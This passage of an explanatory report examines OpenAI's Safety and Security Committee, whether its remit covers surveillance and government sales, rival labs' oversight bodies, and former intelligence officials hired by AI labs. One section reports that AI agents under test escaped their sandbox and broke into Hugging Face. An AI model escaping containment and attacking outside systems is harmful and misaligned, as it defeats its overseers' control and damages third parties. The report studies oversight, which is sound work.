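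Christiano is also a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests advanced models. He will stay out of OpenAI matters and all model evaluations there, which protects the government's testing from his tie to OpenAI. This doesn't address the risk that he might one day help to judge a sale to the government while advising it, although his centre is part of the Commerce Department and has no intelligence role.

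### What the committee can stop

The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, gives the fullest public account of the SSC's powers. The committee oversees and reviews OpenAI's "safety and security processes and practices" in developing and deploying models. A contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions in that area. The committee can require the company to reduce a risk and, as a last resort, halt the release of a model or AI system.

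The SSC can halt a model's release even if the thresholds in OpenAI's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, would permit it. Those thresholds cover dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, in cyberattacks and in AI research, but not in surveillance. The committee could therefore halt the release of a new model because it was far better than its predecessors at working out who wrote an anonymous post, even though the framework would not stop the release on that ground.

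The SSC belongs to the Foundation because its directors and the company's owe different duties. The company's directors normally weigh the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, against investors' interests. The Foundation's directors owe their duties to the mission and to the public. On safety and security issues, even the company's directors must consider only the mission.

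The attorneys general can also enforce a charity's duties in court. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) points out that they could in principle intervene if the SSC let through a dangerous model for commercial reasons. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the attorney general as the representative of OpenAI's beneficiaries, in this case "all of humanity". Foreigners are as much the Foundation's beneficiaries as Americans are, and the committee's duty covers both, although Section 702 protects Americans much better. However, a state attorney general seems unlikely to go to court over American spying abroad.

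As chair, Kolter may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He receives everything its directors regularly receive, plus anything else they get about the safety and security of AI. His access therefore depends on what executives show the directors. He can read the board papers on a defence contract if executives bring it to the board, but these rights don't help him if they sign it without telling the board. The agreements also don't entitle him to classified details of how an agency uses a model.

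OpenAI Group must also give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, research and technology it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The SSC could presumably ask the board to demand a few engineers to examine government deployments, though there is no public sign that it has.

### Does surveillance fall within its remit?

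When OpenAI announced the SSC in May 2024, the committee could only give advice, but its remit was broad. It covered critical safety and security decisions for OpenAI's "projects and operations", which could easily have included a government contract or the handling of a subpoena. When the committee gained real power in September 2024, OpenAI described its remit more narrowly, as the processes that guide model development and deployment, and the 2025 agreements use similar words. None of these texts mentions surveillance, government customers, users' privacy or official demands for data. The negotiators could have included such a specific concern in the agreements, since they did include a clause about risks to teenagers.

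The table shows how the wording seems to apply to decisions that affect surveillance. Only the first answer is certain. The board resolution of 15 September 2024 that grants the SSC its authority is not public, and neither is the contract that contains its approval right.

| Decision | Within the SSC's remit? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model that is very good at identifying anonymous writers | Yes | The committee can halt any release |
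| Building a version for an intelligence agency that refuses fewer requests | Probably | OpenAI would be developing and deploying a new system |
| Selling an existing model to that agency | Unclear | "Deployment" may mean only a launch, or also a new use |
| Protecting stored chats from hackers | Probably | This is a security practice, though its link to model deployment is looser |
| Deciding how long to keep users' chats | Probably not | OpenAI would normally treat this as a matter of privacy and product design |
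| Answering a warrant for a user's chats | Almost certainly not | The company has a legal duty that doesn't depend on how it develops or releases models |

The sale of an existing model is the most important unclear case, because most government use begins that way. A company that installs its model on a military network has deployed it, in the ordinary sense of the word. Kolter also told O'Brien that the committee deals with "the entire swath of safety and security issues" that widely used AI raises, including its effects on mental health. If harm to mental health counts as a safety issue, the use of a model to help track people could count as one too.

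However, almost everything OpenAI has published about the SSC's work concerns launches. The approval right must also be "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring. OpenAI already had a Pentagon contract by then, but nobody outside the company seems to know whether the committee reviewed it. If it did, such reviews are part of that practice, and OpenAI would have trouble excluding them now. If it didn't, OpenAI has a good argument that the committee's role never included sales.

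The text gives some support to a committee that wants to review surveillance. The rule that members consider only the mission covers safety and security issues, "including" all actions that SSC members take in that role. A member could argue that once the committee takes up a contract, revenue can't be a reason to approve it. OpenAI's Charter, a 2018 statement of principles that the company must publish under the California agreement, also promises to avoid enabling uses of AI that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". Mass surveillance of dissidents would clearly do both. But a member who favoured a sale could reply that helping a democratic government to defend itself also benefits humanity. The Charter also doesn't bind the company as its certificate of incorporation does.

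A wider remit would achieve less for warrants and other data demands. The SSC couldn't lawfully tell OpenAI to ignore a valid court order. It could press the company to contest doubtful orders, or to delete chats sooner so it had less to hand over, but a privacy team or the ordinary board could do the same.

### Protection from thieves and protection from the state

Much of the confusion about the SSC comes from the word "security", which OpenAI uses mainly to mean cybersecurity. Its September 2024 update lists measures such as limiting what each employee can see, adding staff to watch for intrusions around the clock and sharing information about threats with other AI companies. Kolter's examples include guarding model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and preventing malicious web pages from tricking AI agents into leaking data.

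These measures protect users against some kinds of state surveillance. When the NSA and GCHQ tapped the links between Google's data centres, Google responded by encrypting the traffic. Good security is a strong defence against an agency that breaks in, especially a foreign one, but it doesn't protect data from an agency that has a warrant, because the company then has to unlock the data itself. It also doesn't restrict a government customer that analyses its own files with a model it has paid for.

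The two aims can even conflict. A lab that fears Chinese or Russian hackers has good reason to seek help from the NSA, which knows more about those hackers than almost anyone. Closer contact with the agency may make the lab's models harder to steal, but it may also make the lab more willing to supply the agency.

### What other labs have

None of OpenAI's main competitors is known to have a board committee with the same power to halt a release. The closest equivalents were set up for different purposes, which limits what a comparison can show.

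| Body | Who chooses its members | What it can block | Public ruling on surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's SSC | The Foundation's board | Model releases and company actions on safety and security | None known |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The existing trustees | Nothing directly; it elects a majority of the company's directors | None known |
| Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council | Management | Projects, as far as executives allow | None known |
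| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta chose the first co-chairs; members now help to choose their successors | Meta's decisions about particular posts | None on data access |
| Meta's privacy committee | Meta's board, from its independent directors | Nothing directly; it oversees the privacy programme | None known |

Anthropic set up its trust in 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, which makes them more clearly independent than most of OpenAI's directors. But they act by choosing directors, which is a slow way to influence a contract that executives may sign in a week. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, Amodei announced the decision, and the trust published no ruling. A determined chief executive may therefore matter more than a committee, though the trust may have made it easier for Amodei to turn down the money.

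Google DeepMind's council consists of insiders and reviews the lab's projects against Google's AI principles. Those principles used to rule out surveillance technology "violating internationally accepted norms". Google removed that pledge in February 2025, and the council did not publicly object. An earlier DeepMind panel, made up of outside reviewers, came closer to ruling on a privacy question. From 2016 it examined the company's health work, which included an app that used the records of 1.6 million London hospital patients. The panel could not veto anything, but it published critical annual reports. Google closed the panel in 2018 when it absorbed DeepMind's health team.

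Meta's Oversight Board hears appeals about posts on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta must follow its decisions in individual cases. Peters compared it with the SSC in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board* and noted that none of the Oversight Board's members sits on Meta's board of directors. In 2022 the Oversight Board overturned the removal of a drill music track that London's police had asked Instagram to review, and it urged Meta to publish more about such requests. Although the government request in this case was to remove speech rather than hand over data, the case shows that a company can let outsiders judge its dealings with the police and publish the result.

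Meta also has a board privacy committee, which the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer regulator, required in a 2019 settlement over the company's misuse of data. An outside assessor reports to the committee. The settlement mostly covers Meta's own use of people's information, so the committee is not a check on the state. The attorneys general did not ask OpenAI to create a privacy committee.

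xAI, which Elon Musk controls, seems to have no comparable body.

### Who watches the committee?

Critics usually complain that the SSC isn't independent enough. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, an October 2026 scorecard by critics, calls this a structural conflict of interest because the same people must put the mission first in one role and seek a higher valuation in the other. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that OpenAI did not answer when the news site CalMatters asked how it would preserve the Foundation's independence. OpenAI's *Our structure* defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance" and to make the mission and commercial success advance together.

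The committee is more independent than the full board. Two of its five members sit only on the Foundation's board, and Christiano was appointed about six weeks before the deadline for adding a second such director. Before he joined, Not For Private Gain counted six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Only one of them, D'Angelo, is on the committee, and he was counted because Quora's chatbot platform is a large OpenAI customer. The committee's voting rules are not public, but if it decides by simple majority, the three members who sit on both boards could outvote the other two.

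Secrecy seems a more serious problem than overlapping boards. The SSC does not publish its decisions. In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted a release, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. But in May 2026 he testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that on many other occasions its requests for information had delayed a model. He reported no resistance from the company.

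This testimony is good evidence that the committee does more than approve whatever executives propose, and Not For Private Gain accepted it as showing that OpenAI had complied with the clause on halting releases. The testimony doesn't identify which models were late or why. The coalition asked OpenAI to explain how it interprets "safety and security", to release the 2024 board resolution, and to disclose whether the SSC had reviewed its contract with the Pentagon. OpenAI could easily answer these questions without revealing military secrets. For example, it could say whether the committee approved the contract without giving any details of it.

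OpenAI has some reason to keep the committee's discussions private. Executives may be less candid about a model's weaknesses if they expect the press to report what they say, and knowing about some of those weaknesses would help attackers. These concerns don't apply to the committee's terms of reference, which contain no such information.

The coalition also doubts that five people with other jobs can supervise a company of OpenAI's size. It found no public evidence that the SSC has its own staff. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the Musk case that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation. Critics took this as a sign that the Foundation's leaders don't see oversight as its main job. To the extent that OpenAI has responded, it says the committee meets regularly with the company's safety and security teams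 and receives reports on models before and after release.

That arrangement works only if those teams are strong and candid. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded its catastrophic-risk assessment team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had released its Astra models without the risk assessments it had promised to publish (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). In February, OpenAI had rejected a similar complaint about an earlier model.

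### The Hugging Face hack and the dismissed researchers

The largest public test of the SSC's oversight involved a security breach rather than surveillance. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped from their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 took part in the attack. In late June, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping the tests was unnecessary. About a week after the attack, once Hugging Face had made it public, OpenAI learned that its models were responsible.

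It is not publicly known whether anyone told the SSC about the earlier warnings. The coalition suspects that oversight was too weak, while OpenAI notes that the committee is overseeing the investigation. Both could be right, since a committee can competently supervise an inquiry into events it missed. The incident is a reason for pessimism about whether such committees can restrain surveillance. OpenAI took a week to recognise the agents even though they were running on its own infrastructure, where its staff could inspect the logs. An agency running a model on a classified network would probably be much harder to supervise, and its analysts would have reasons to keep their work private.

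Christiano joined about seven weeks after the disclosure. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of advanced AI to an acceptable level. He put the chance of such a catastrophe at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three. A committee member with those estimates could reasonably spend nearly all of a part-time job on loss of control and leave surveillance to someone else. Christiano said he was encouraged that the other members took these issues seriously. He also asked the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but the SSC has so far given outsiders nothing on surveillance that they could verify.

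A committee without investigators depends on employees who are willing to speak up. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who then wrote to the SSC and two other bodies. Their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, argues that the abrupt dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. The three deny leaking information about OpenAI's models to the press and say they believed their contacts with outsiders were part of their jobs. One describes opening a sensitive email by accident and reporting it within minutes. This is their side of an employment dispute, and OpenAI may have had evidence they didn't know about. But even if the dismissals were justified, other employees would be just as unsure which conversations could get them fired. An engineer who suspected that an agency was using a model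 to profile protesters would be equally unsure whom to tell.

The researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let independent assessors work inside the company, and to set clear rules for contact with outside groups. OpenAI began such a programme the next month. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the organisations that will examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. Government contracts are not among these subjects, though an assessor who studies the monitoring systems may learn how much of its customers' activity OpenAI can see.

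## Why do critics object to hires from the intelligence services?

Critics object because former intelligence officials may bring old loyalties and contacts into companies that store millions of private conversations. They fear these officials will encourage a lab to sell to their former agencies, or quietly help those agencies get access to users' data. Much of the argument is about Paul Nakasone, who ran the NSA for nearly six years before joining OpenAI's board. His record gives critics some reason to distrust his judgement about surveillance. But there is no public evidence that he, or any other former official at a frontier lab, has given an agency access to users' data.

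### How Nakasone joined OpenAI

Nakasone was a career Army officer who helped create US Cyber Command, which defends American networks and attacks foreign ones. President Trump picked him in 2018 to lead both Cyber Command and the NSA, and he kept both jobs under President Biden, according to Fortune's *OpenAI just beefed up its security credibility* (2024). He retired in February 2024. He then became the founding director of a national defence institute at Vanderbilt University, according to the university's *Retired U.S. Army General Paul Nakasone appointed to OpenAI Board of Directors* (2024).

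His two government jobs help explain why people disagree so sharply about his appointment. He dealt with foreign hackers as head of Cyber Command, so his advice is clearly useful to a company whose models are worth stealing. But as head of the NSA, he also oversaw the interception of other people's communications.

OpenAI appointed him to its board and the SSC on 13 June 2024, four months after he retired. It said he would help protect its supercomputers, its model weights and "the data entrusted to us by customers", and advise on using AI to detect attacks on hospitals, schools and banks. OpenAI described his work at the NSA as protecting the country's digital infrastructure. It did not mention the agency's main business, intercepting foreign communications, or sales to the government.

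The next day, Edward Snowden told people never to trust OpenAI or its products and called the appointment "a willful, calculated betrayal of the rights of every person on earth" (Roytburg, 2024, *Edward Snowden eviscerates OpenAI's decision*). He said there was only one reason to put an NSA director on a board, but did not say what it was. A day later, he added that AI, combined with two decades of stored surveillance data, would give "truly terrible powers" to a few unaccountable people, according to The Decoder's *Edward Snowden warns against ChatGPT and OpenAI*.

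Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, said drily that he saw "some solid logic" in hiring a former head of the NSA, because he expected mass surveillance of populations to be the biggest application of AI. Windows Central's *Edward Snowden labels OpenAI's new board appointment* presents Green and Snowden as agreeing. They do share a view of where AI is heading, but Green was arguing that if governments will pay most for surveillance, a company would be sensible to recruit someone who knows the buyers.

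Neither man produced evidence that Nakasone would pass users' chats to the NSA. Snowden's second comment doesn't depend on Nakasone doing so, because the stored data Snowden was worried about already belongs to the agencies. His claim that there could be only one reason for the appointment is too strong, because OpenAI had a security problem that Nakasone was qualified to help with.

### His record on surveillance

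The programmes that Snowden exposed in 2013 began well before Nakasone took over the NSA, and the bulk collection of phone records had ended by the time he arrived. A narrower programme had replaced it. In June 2018, a few weeks after he took charge, the NSA said it was deleting the call records it had gathered since 2015, because phone companies had sent it some that it had no authority to receive. It stopped collecting call records under the narrower programme in 2019, while he was still in charge.

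Nakasone has defended Section 702 for years. At a forum held by a federal privacy watchdog in January 2023, he called the law "irreplaceable". NSA's *GEN Nakasone Engages in FISA Section 702 Forum* (2023) lists his examples, including foreign ransomware attacks on critical infrastructure and the operation against Ayman al-Zawahiri, the leader of al-Qaeda. Federal Times (2023) reported that in December 2023 he described Section 702 as the most important authority his staff used and said a lapse would be disastrous.

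In *Avoiding Another 9/11*, an article he wrote after retiring, Nakasone asks Congress for a "clean" renewal of Section 702, meaning one without new restrictions such as a warrant requirement. He says Section 702 is targeted and "not a mass surveillance tool". He also argues that having a limited tool makes overreaction less likely, because a government without one might grab broader powers after an attack. The NSA's warrantless programmes did begin in the weeks after 11 September 2001, which supports his argument but doesn't explain why the limited tool should lack a warrant requirement. The article is undated, and Congress was debating renewal both in April 2024, shortly before he joined OpenAI's board, and in April 2026, when he was a director.

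The NSA's purchases of internet records are better grounds for concern than its director's defense of Section 702, because the agency’s purchases relied on a gap in the law that Congress had never explicitly approved. Any NSA director would probably have defended Section 702, and Congress renewed it in 2024.

In a letter to Senator Ron Wyden dated 11 December 2023, Nakasone confirmed that the NSA buys "netflow" data, which shows which internet addresses exchanged data, when and how much, but not its content. He said the purchases cover "wholly domestic internet communications" as well as other traffic (quoted in Lawfare). A netflow record might show that someone's home connection contacted the website of a suicide hotline or a clinic that prescribes abortion pills by post, both examples given by Wyden (2024).

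Nakasone called the netflow data critical to protecting the companies that supply the US military, according to JURIST's *US senator releases letter alleging NSA buys personal data without warrant* (2024). This is plausible, since security analysts use netflow to trace hackers from one machine to another. But the NSA also buys commercially available data for other purposes. Engadget's *NSA admits to buying Americans’ web browsing data from brokers without warrants* quotes his list, which includes foreign intelligence and "other authorized mission purposes".

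He denied buying location data from phones "known to be used in the United States", according to Nextgov/FCW's *NSA illegally purchases Americans’ internet data without a warrant, senator says* (2024). Techdirt's *Well, That’s Everyone* points out that this was the letter's only firm denial, and that Wyden was mainly asking about internet records. Because it says "known to be", the denial also doesn't cover phones whose location the agency hasn't established.

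Cyber Command had also bought access to internet metadata and was one of several defence agencies with such contracts (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, 2022), though some purchases may have started before Nakasone took command.

It is not clear that any of this was illegal. Wyden relied on a recent Federal Trade Commission order that required X-Mode Social, a data broker, to get people's informed consent before selling their location data. He argued that internet metadata can be equally sensitive, but acknowledged that the order covered only location data. Ronald Moultrie, then the Pentagon's top intelligence official, wrote that he knew of no law requiring a court order for data that foreign governments and private companies could buy just as easily.

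The public learned about the purchases only because Wyden pressed the government to disclose them. The Pentagon told his office about them in March 2021 but refused two months later to let him publish the information, although it was unclassified. *Wyden Releases Documents Confirming the NSA Buys Americans’ Internet Browsing Records* (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, 2024) describes how he then blocked the confirmation of Nakasone's successor, Timothy Haugh, until the government allowed the disclosure. Nakasone may not have decided to keep the purchases secret, but his agency benefited from the secrecy. Critics can fairly ask whether someone used to such secrecy would press OpenAI to be open about its own dealings with the government.

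### What he has said since joining the board

Nakasone has said little in public about how OpenAI should handle surveillance. The main exception came on 2 March 2026, days after the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that can bar a company from defence work. Axios' *Not a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that he told a conference the label was wrong and that the country needed Anthropic, OpenAI and every other maker of large language models to work with the government.

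He was defending a competitor of the company he helps to govern, against an administration that had signed a deal with OpenAI only days earlier. That counts against the idea that he simply does what the national security agencies want. However, he asked for closer cooperation between labs and the government, and he didn't endorse Anthropic's limits on surveillance.

He said the government's surveillance powers must comply with the Fourth Amendment, FISA and presidential orders, and that lawmakers should think about how to monitor military uses of AI. He also said Americans tend to see government surveillance as bad and need to be able to trust the NSA to follow "the letter of the law".

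He is demanding that the law be followed, as he did when he was NSA director. The law allows agencies to buy records about millions of people and to search for Americans' messages in the Section 702 database, so a lab that adopted his standard would permit both. He goes somewhat further in calling for lawmakers to monitor military AI, but he doesn't seem to have said what they should look for.

### Other people who have moved

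Former national security officials know different things, though critics often group them together. An intelligence officer knows how agencies collect data and whom to call about it. A military leader is more likely to know what commanders need and how the Pentagon buys things, while a policy official knows how laws and budgets get written. The table lists the best-documented moves.

| Person | Earlier career | Role at the lab |
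|---|---|---|
| Paul Nakasone | Military and intelligence: head of Cyber Command and the NSA | OpenAI director, from June 2024 |
| Aristedes Mahairas | Law enforcement: nearly 24 years at the FBI | OpenAI's global head of corporate security, from August 2025 |
| Katrina Mulligan | Policy: Pentagon, National Security Council and Justice Department | OpenAI's head of national security partnerships |
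| Dean Ball | Policy: White House adviser on AI | Head of OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, from July 2026 |
| Dan Driscoll | Military and policy: Army officer, later Secretary of the Army | OpenAI's senior counselor for national security modernization, from November 2026 |
| David Cohen | Intelligence: twice deputy director of the CIA | Anthropic adviser, from August 2025 |
| Dave Luber | Intelligence: the NSA's director of cybersecurity | Anthropic adviser, from August 2025 |
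| Christopher Fonzone | Law: general counsel of ODNI, which oversees the intelligence agencies | Anthropic adviser, from August 2025 |
| Tarun Chhabra | Policy: National Security Council | Anthropic's head of national security policy, from 2025 |
| Dina Powell McCormick | Policy: deputy national security adviser | Meta director in 2025, then president from January 2026 |

Driscoll resigned as Army Secretary in September 2026 after reported clashes with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, and OpenAI announced his new job two months later. OpenAI said he would work mainly with US allies and help its teams understand what national security institutions need. Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University, said that OpenAI was hiring prominent officials to strengthen its relationship and its business with government, and that hiring Driscoll could raise concerns about conflicts of interest (Rogelberg,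 2026, *OpenAI's hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*).

Anthropic has recruited more former officials as advisers. Anthropic (2025) named 11 people to its National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council, including Cohen, Luber and Fonzone. The others include two former senators, two former heads of the agency that looks after US nuclear weapons, and Patrick Shanahan, a former acting Secretary of Defense. The council has no power over the company, but one member, Richard Fontaine, also joined the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses most of Anthropic's directors. According to Anthropic, he previously worked at the National Security Council and the State Department.

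Anthropic was more open than OpenAI about why it wanted these people. It said the council would help it deepen its partnerships with the government and find uses for its models in areas including intelligence analysis. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government* described the council as a way to secure national security business, an interpretation that Anthropic's announcement largely supports.

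Google gained many security veterans in 2022 when it bought Mandiant, a cyberattack investigation company founded by Kevin Mandia, a former Air Force officer. Meta's best-known recruit from national security is Powell McCormick, who comes from policy and finance. xAI has no widely known senior former intelligence official, but SpaceX, which took over xAI in February 2026, had earlier hired Terrence O'Shaughnessy, a retired Air Force general.

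People have also moved from labs into government. In June 2025, when Driscoll was Army Secretary, the US Army made four technology executives part-time lieutenant colonels in a new unit, Detachment 201. They included Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, and Bob McGrew, who had recently left OpenAI. The appointments show how small the group of people moving between these companies and government is, but they don't suggest that anyone promised Driscoll a job.

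Elon Musk's case was more serious than those of the former officials listed above because he, unlike them, had direct influence over both an AI supplier and a potential customer. While in control of xAI, he led the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) from January to May 2025. DOGE was a White House cost-cutting project whose staff gained access to databases at many federal agencies. Reuters reported in May 2025 that DOGE was expanding the use of xAI's chatbot, Grok, to analyse government data.

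### Keith Alexander at Amazon

Amazon faced the same criticism four years before OpenAI did, when it added Keith Alexander to its board in September 2020. Alexander had run the NSA from 2005 to 2014 and was in charge of the programmes that Snowden exposed. Snowden joked that "Hey Alexa", the phrase that wakes Amazon's voice assistant, was short for "Hey Keith Alexander".

Less than a year later, the NSA chose Amazon for a cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. Microsoft, the losing bidder, protested, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, found that the NSA had evaluated parts of the bids unreasonably. The NSA reevaluated the bids and chose Amazon again in 2022.

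There is no public evidence that Alexander lobbied for the contract, or that Alexa users' recordings reached the NSA because of him, although the award looks like what critics of such appointments predict. The GAO's decision was about how the NSA scored the proposals, not about Alexander. Amazon was the largest cloud company in the world and had won a $600 million cloud contract from the CIA in 2013, when Alexander was still running the NSA, so it might well have won this contract without him on its board.

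### Do former officials win contracts?

Economists have found that connections can be worth money in other industries. Eitan Goldman, Jörg Rocholl and Jongil So (2013) found that large American companies with Republican ties on their boards won more government contracts after the Republicans took both houses of Congress in the 1994 elections, while those with Democratic ties won fewer. Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen (2012) found that lobbyists who had once worked for a senator lost about 24 per cent of their revenue when that senator left office. The lobbyists knew as much about the Senate as before, so their clients had apparently been paying partly for access.

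Neither study covers intelligence agencies or AI, but the lobbying result suggests that a former official's contacts lose value as colleagues leave. Trump fired Haugh, Nakasone's successor at the NSA, in April 2025. Driscoll left the Pentagon on bad terms with Defense Secretary Hegseth, so he may be more useful for explaining how the Army works than for getting access to Hegseth.

To show that a hire won a contract, an investigator would need records of that person approaching the buyers, or evidence that labs tend to do better than their rivals after such hires. So far the evidence for such a tendency is weak. Anthropic had its Pentagon agreement, worth up to $200 million, before it set up its advisory council. Google and xAI got agreements with the same ceiling in July 2025 without a former NSA head on their boards. Claude was for some time the only AI model authorised for classified settings,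 according to Fortune (2026), even though Nakasone was on the board of OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor.

This comparison is crude because the four companies have different products and partners. OpenAI might have done worse without Nakasone. It also expanded into defence by partnering with Anduril, a weapons company, six months after he joined. But OpenAI had removed its general ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, five months before his appointment, so its interest in defence may have led to the appointment rather than resulted from it.

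Officials might also favour a company while still in office because they hope to work there later. At the Pentagon, Driscoll pushed for commercial software instead of custom-built systems, which could help OpenAI but also nearly every other software company. Nobody has shown that he had OpenAI in mind.

US law addresses part of this problem. It generally bars former senior officials from lobbying their old department for at least a year, and permanently bars them from representing a company on specific contracts they handled. But they can usually still explain to their new colleagues how the department makes decisions. In 2008 the Government Accountability Office reported that 52 defence contractors employed 2,435 former Pentagon officials who had held senior or procurement jobs, and that at least nine of these officials could have been working on contracts they had once overseen. No similar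 public count exists for AI labs.

### Do they change company policy?

A former official could persuade a lab to accept uses of its models that it would otherwise refuse. Meeting minutes, draft contracts or testimony from colleagues could show this, but the public has very little such evidence and has to rely mostly on what the hires say and what the companies do.

Their public statements don't all take the same side. Mulligan, a former national security official, has spoken in favour of OpenAI's Pentagon contract, but in March 2026 she also publicly announced that the NSA and other defence intelligence agencies could not use OpenAI's services under it without a separate modification. Nolan (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*, reports that the company was then facing a backlash from employees and customers, so her statement may reflect the backlash more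 than her own views.

Ball criticised the Trump administration more openly. Shortly before starting at OpenAI, he warned about a plan to classify AI testing and move oversight into the intelligence agencies (Richmond, 2026, *New OpenAI Hire Warns Government Monopoly on AI*). OpenAI presumably knew his opinions when it recruited him.

Anthropic is the strongest counterexample to the idea that such advisers make a lab compliant. Six months after it appointed a former CIA deputy director and a former NSA cybersecurity chief to its council, it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. But the advisers' private advice is unknown, and they may have argued against the refusal and lost. They may also have helped Anthropic sell other intelligence work, which was part of their stated job.

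Still, advisers have less power than directors. Nakasone can vote on OpenAI's business and, as a member of the SSC, help decide whether a model is released. A person in his position could block a proposal or ask executives to reconsider it without creating a public record.

### Could a hire open a private channel for data?

An agency that wanted a user's chats might ask a trusted former colleague at the company instead of sending a legal demand. This is the most alarming possibility, and Snowden's warning seems to point towards it. Evidence could include a disclosure made without a warrant or directive, an access log showing that someone copied conversations, or an account from an employee who saw it happen. No such evidence about a frontier lab has become public.

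A director would have trouble doing this alone. Board members don't normally have access to chat logs, so Nakasone would need help from executives or engineers, any of whom might refuse or tell someone. The Stored Communications Act generally forbids such voluntary disclosures, and a lab that made one could face lawsuits. Agencies have less need for favours when they can get a warrant or, for a foreigner abroad, use a Section 702 directive.

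After the attacks of 11 September 2001, AT&T and other phone companies gave the NSA access to calls and emails for years without the court orders that the law normally required, and in 2008 Congress protected them from lawsuits. Neither the law nor the number of people involved guarantees that a company will refuse to help. The phone companies' cooperation grew out of their long relationships with the government, so critics don't think formal rules fully answer their worry.

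Ordinary conversations could matter too, even if nobody copies any users' chats. A former official might tell an agency which kinds of data a lab keeps, or advise executives that contesting a secret order would be pointless. Proof of such conversations would probably have to come from the people who took part.

### Hiring against foreign spies

The best-supported reason for many of these hires is that foreign governments want to steal the labs' technology. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a *Financial Times* investigation which found that OpenAI had hired from the CIA and separated parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Anthropic had recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that even senior vice-presidents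 need permission to visit.

The companies have reasons to emphasise this threat, since it makes their technology and their recruits sound important. But they have also described it in documents where false statements could bring legal trouble. Anthropic told investors, in a filing before its November 2026 stock market listing, that people with false identities had applied for jobs there and that it expected more to try. It also warned that foreign states could put pressure on existing staff. Former intelligence officers are well suited to spotting both false applicants and staff under pressure.

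The concern gained some support in October 2026, when OpenAI was dealing with an alleged attempt to bug one of its meeting rooms. DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026), in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem*, report that researchers saw it as a reason for AI companies to control employees' access to sensitive information more tightly. The case also supports hiring people who know how to find listening devices, whether or not a foreign state was behind this attempt.

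Critics of Nakasone rarely mention that a counterintelligence programme could make it harder for the public to learn about surveillance, even if the programme is well run and intended only to stop foreign spies. A team that watches for employees copying secret files will also notice an engineer who gathers evidence that an agency is misusing a model. The researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October said their former colleagues had become afraid to raise concerns, though nobody has shown that former intelligence officers caused that fear.

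### What a background proves, and what silence proves

A former official's career is good evidence of what and whom they know, and sometimes of their views, as with Nakasone's defence of Section 702. But it can't show that user data has reached the government or that a company won a contract because of the hire.

The lack of public evidence for a private channel is weaker reassurance than companies might like. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a given hire has opened one, and a 20 per cent chance that the public would have found out by now if so. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a channel exists after a period of silence:

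(0.10 × 0.80) ÷ (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90) ≈ 8 per cent

Two years without a scandal should therefore barely change this person's mind. If the public had an 80 per cent chance of finding out, the same two years would reduce the figure to about 2 per cent. The lack of a scandal is stronger evidence about large contracts than about secret data requests, because losing bidders complain and auditors sometimes investigate.

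These numbers are only illustrations, and the calculation doesn't justify starting at 10 per cent. Someone who starts at 1 per cent should end up at about 0.8 per cent. Snowden starts much higher because he saw classified documents about companies' cooperation with the NSA. His experience is relevant, but those companies mostly acted under legal compulsion, so the documents are poor evidence that a board member affects whether a company cooperates.

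OpenAI could address some of the suspicion by saying whether Nakasone takes part in decisions about selling to the NSA or responding to its demands. Paul Christiano, another member of the SSC, has publicly agreed to stay out of OpenAI matters in his government job. Nakasone seems to have no similar public arrangement, although most people would find his conflict easier to understand than Christiano's.

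## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms?

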